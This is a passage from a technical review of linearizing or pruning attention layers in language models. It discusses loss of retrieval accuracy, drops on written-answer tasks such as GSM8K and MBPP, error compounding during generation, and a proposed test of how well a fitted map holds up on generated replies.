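The lookup score is partly circular, because the same task was used to choose the heads. But with ten heads, accuracy also rose from 27.7% to 71.1% on SWDE, a test of extracting facts from web pages. The original model scored 78.6%.

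Bick and colleagues explain this with two kinds of heads. In a list of prices, one head gathers "scallops" and "50" into the vector of the line break after them. Another finds the line break that matches the question and takes the price from it. Because the update is a sum over heads, an engineer could keep such heads as they are and fit a matrix only to the combined output of the others.

Larger converted models have had similar problems. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested earlier models in which recurrent mechanisms replaced attention. The best kept 68% of the original model's accuracy at finding facts hidden in texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and several scored almost zero. They also limited attention in 27 of Qwen3 4B's 36 layers to the latest 256 tokens and four sink tokens. Retrieval accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell from nearly 100% to 1% or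 less, even though the other nine layers kept full attention.

These failures can be avoided. Raje and colleagues recovered all of the original model's retrieval accuracy with linear attention in the same 27 layers, after training on 3 billion tokens. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) reports that a model that keeps a quarter of its softmax layers retrieves well from texts much longer than those used to train it. *STILL* (2026) selects by token instead of by layer, sending some tokens to softmax attention and the rest to linear attention. All three keep some softmax attention and retrain the model around it, whereas fitting a matrix involves no such retraining.

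### Multi-step reasoning and written answers

Removing eight attention layers from Mistral 7B Instruct barely affects its scores on multiple-choice tests, but He et al. found large drops when the model had to write its answers.

| Test | Intact | Eight attention layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| WinoGrande, choosing what a sentence refers to | 78.8 | 80.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 48.4 | 36.2 |
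| NQ-Open, factual questions | 27.9 | 20.9 |
| NarrativeQA, questions about stories | 16.3 | 9.6 |
| MBPP, short programs | 13.8 | 0.4 |

Different tests use different questions, so part of this contrast could come from differences in difficulty. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) rules that out by selecting questions that a model answers correctly before pruning, both in writing and from a list of options. After pruning, models often fail to write an answer that they can still pick from the list.

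The effect also depends on the task. When Shrestha and colleagues removed single full layers, performance dropped sharply in mathematics and programming, but summaries of news articles stayed about as good. The layers that caused the drops differed between model families, so a layer that is safe to replace in one model may be essential in another.

Even among tests with fixed answers, token-wise maps reduce accuracy much more on some than on others. When Erdogan and colleagues replaced 16 attention layers in Llama 3.1 8B with such maps, accuracy on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, fell only from 81.9 to 81.6, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 65.1 to 39.1. This may be because the MMLU prompts contained five solved examples and lettered options, so the model had to match its answer to the right letter in the prompt.

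### From prompts to generated replies

No published study appears to have measured whether a token-wise map fitted on prompts stays accurate on the replies that a model generates with the map in place. Related work suggests that it may not. In Qwen 2.5 7B with eight attention layers removed, He and colleagues found that the final vectors were much closer to the original model's at the first generated token than at later ones. Both models produce the first token from the same prompt, but each then continues from its own words.

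Small error rates also compound over an answer. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested a Kimi Delta Attention model on finding numbers and codes in long texts. It predicted 91.9% of answer tokens correctly when given the correct preceding tokens, but succeeded in 45.9% of cases when it had to generate the whole answer. The second figure includes one extra task, but independent errors alone would produce such a drop over about nine tokens, since 0.919⁹ ≈ 0.47.

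Raje and colleagues show that their converted Qwen3 4B scored higher after further training on its own text than on text from other sources. They continued its training on 400 million tokens from three sources. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it scored 78.1% after training on existing text, 80.0% on the original model's solutions, and 87.0% on its own. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, the scores were 17.1%, 17.5% and 33.3%. Only its own text contained the mistakes from which it had to recover. Adding the modified model's replies to the data used to fit a matrix may therefore help, although least squares may respond differently from gradual training.

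A direct test would fit the map on prompts and compare its error in four situations:

| Text | Model that supplies the block's inputs | What a rise in error from the row above would mean |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | Intact | (Starting point) |
| Replies by the intact model | Intact | The map fits generated text less well |
| Replies by the modified model | Intact | The modified model writes text that the map fits less well |
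| Replies by the modified model | Modified | Earlier replacements have altered the inputs |

In every row, the true update is what the real block computes from the same inputs. The last two rows can differ only if the map replaces several blocks, because replacing one block doesn't affect the layers before it. Replies come later in the text than prompts, so the comparison needs human-written continuations of the same prompts, scored at the same positions.

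The test should also compare the original model's predictions with those of the model using the linear map at each step of a reply. A suitable measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. He and colleagues show that, for small changes in the scores that softmax turns into probabilities, the divergence is about half the variance of those changes, weighted by each token's probability. Computing it on the same text for both models measures the map's direct effect. Letting each model continue from its own output also includes the effect of earlier differences on later predictions.
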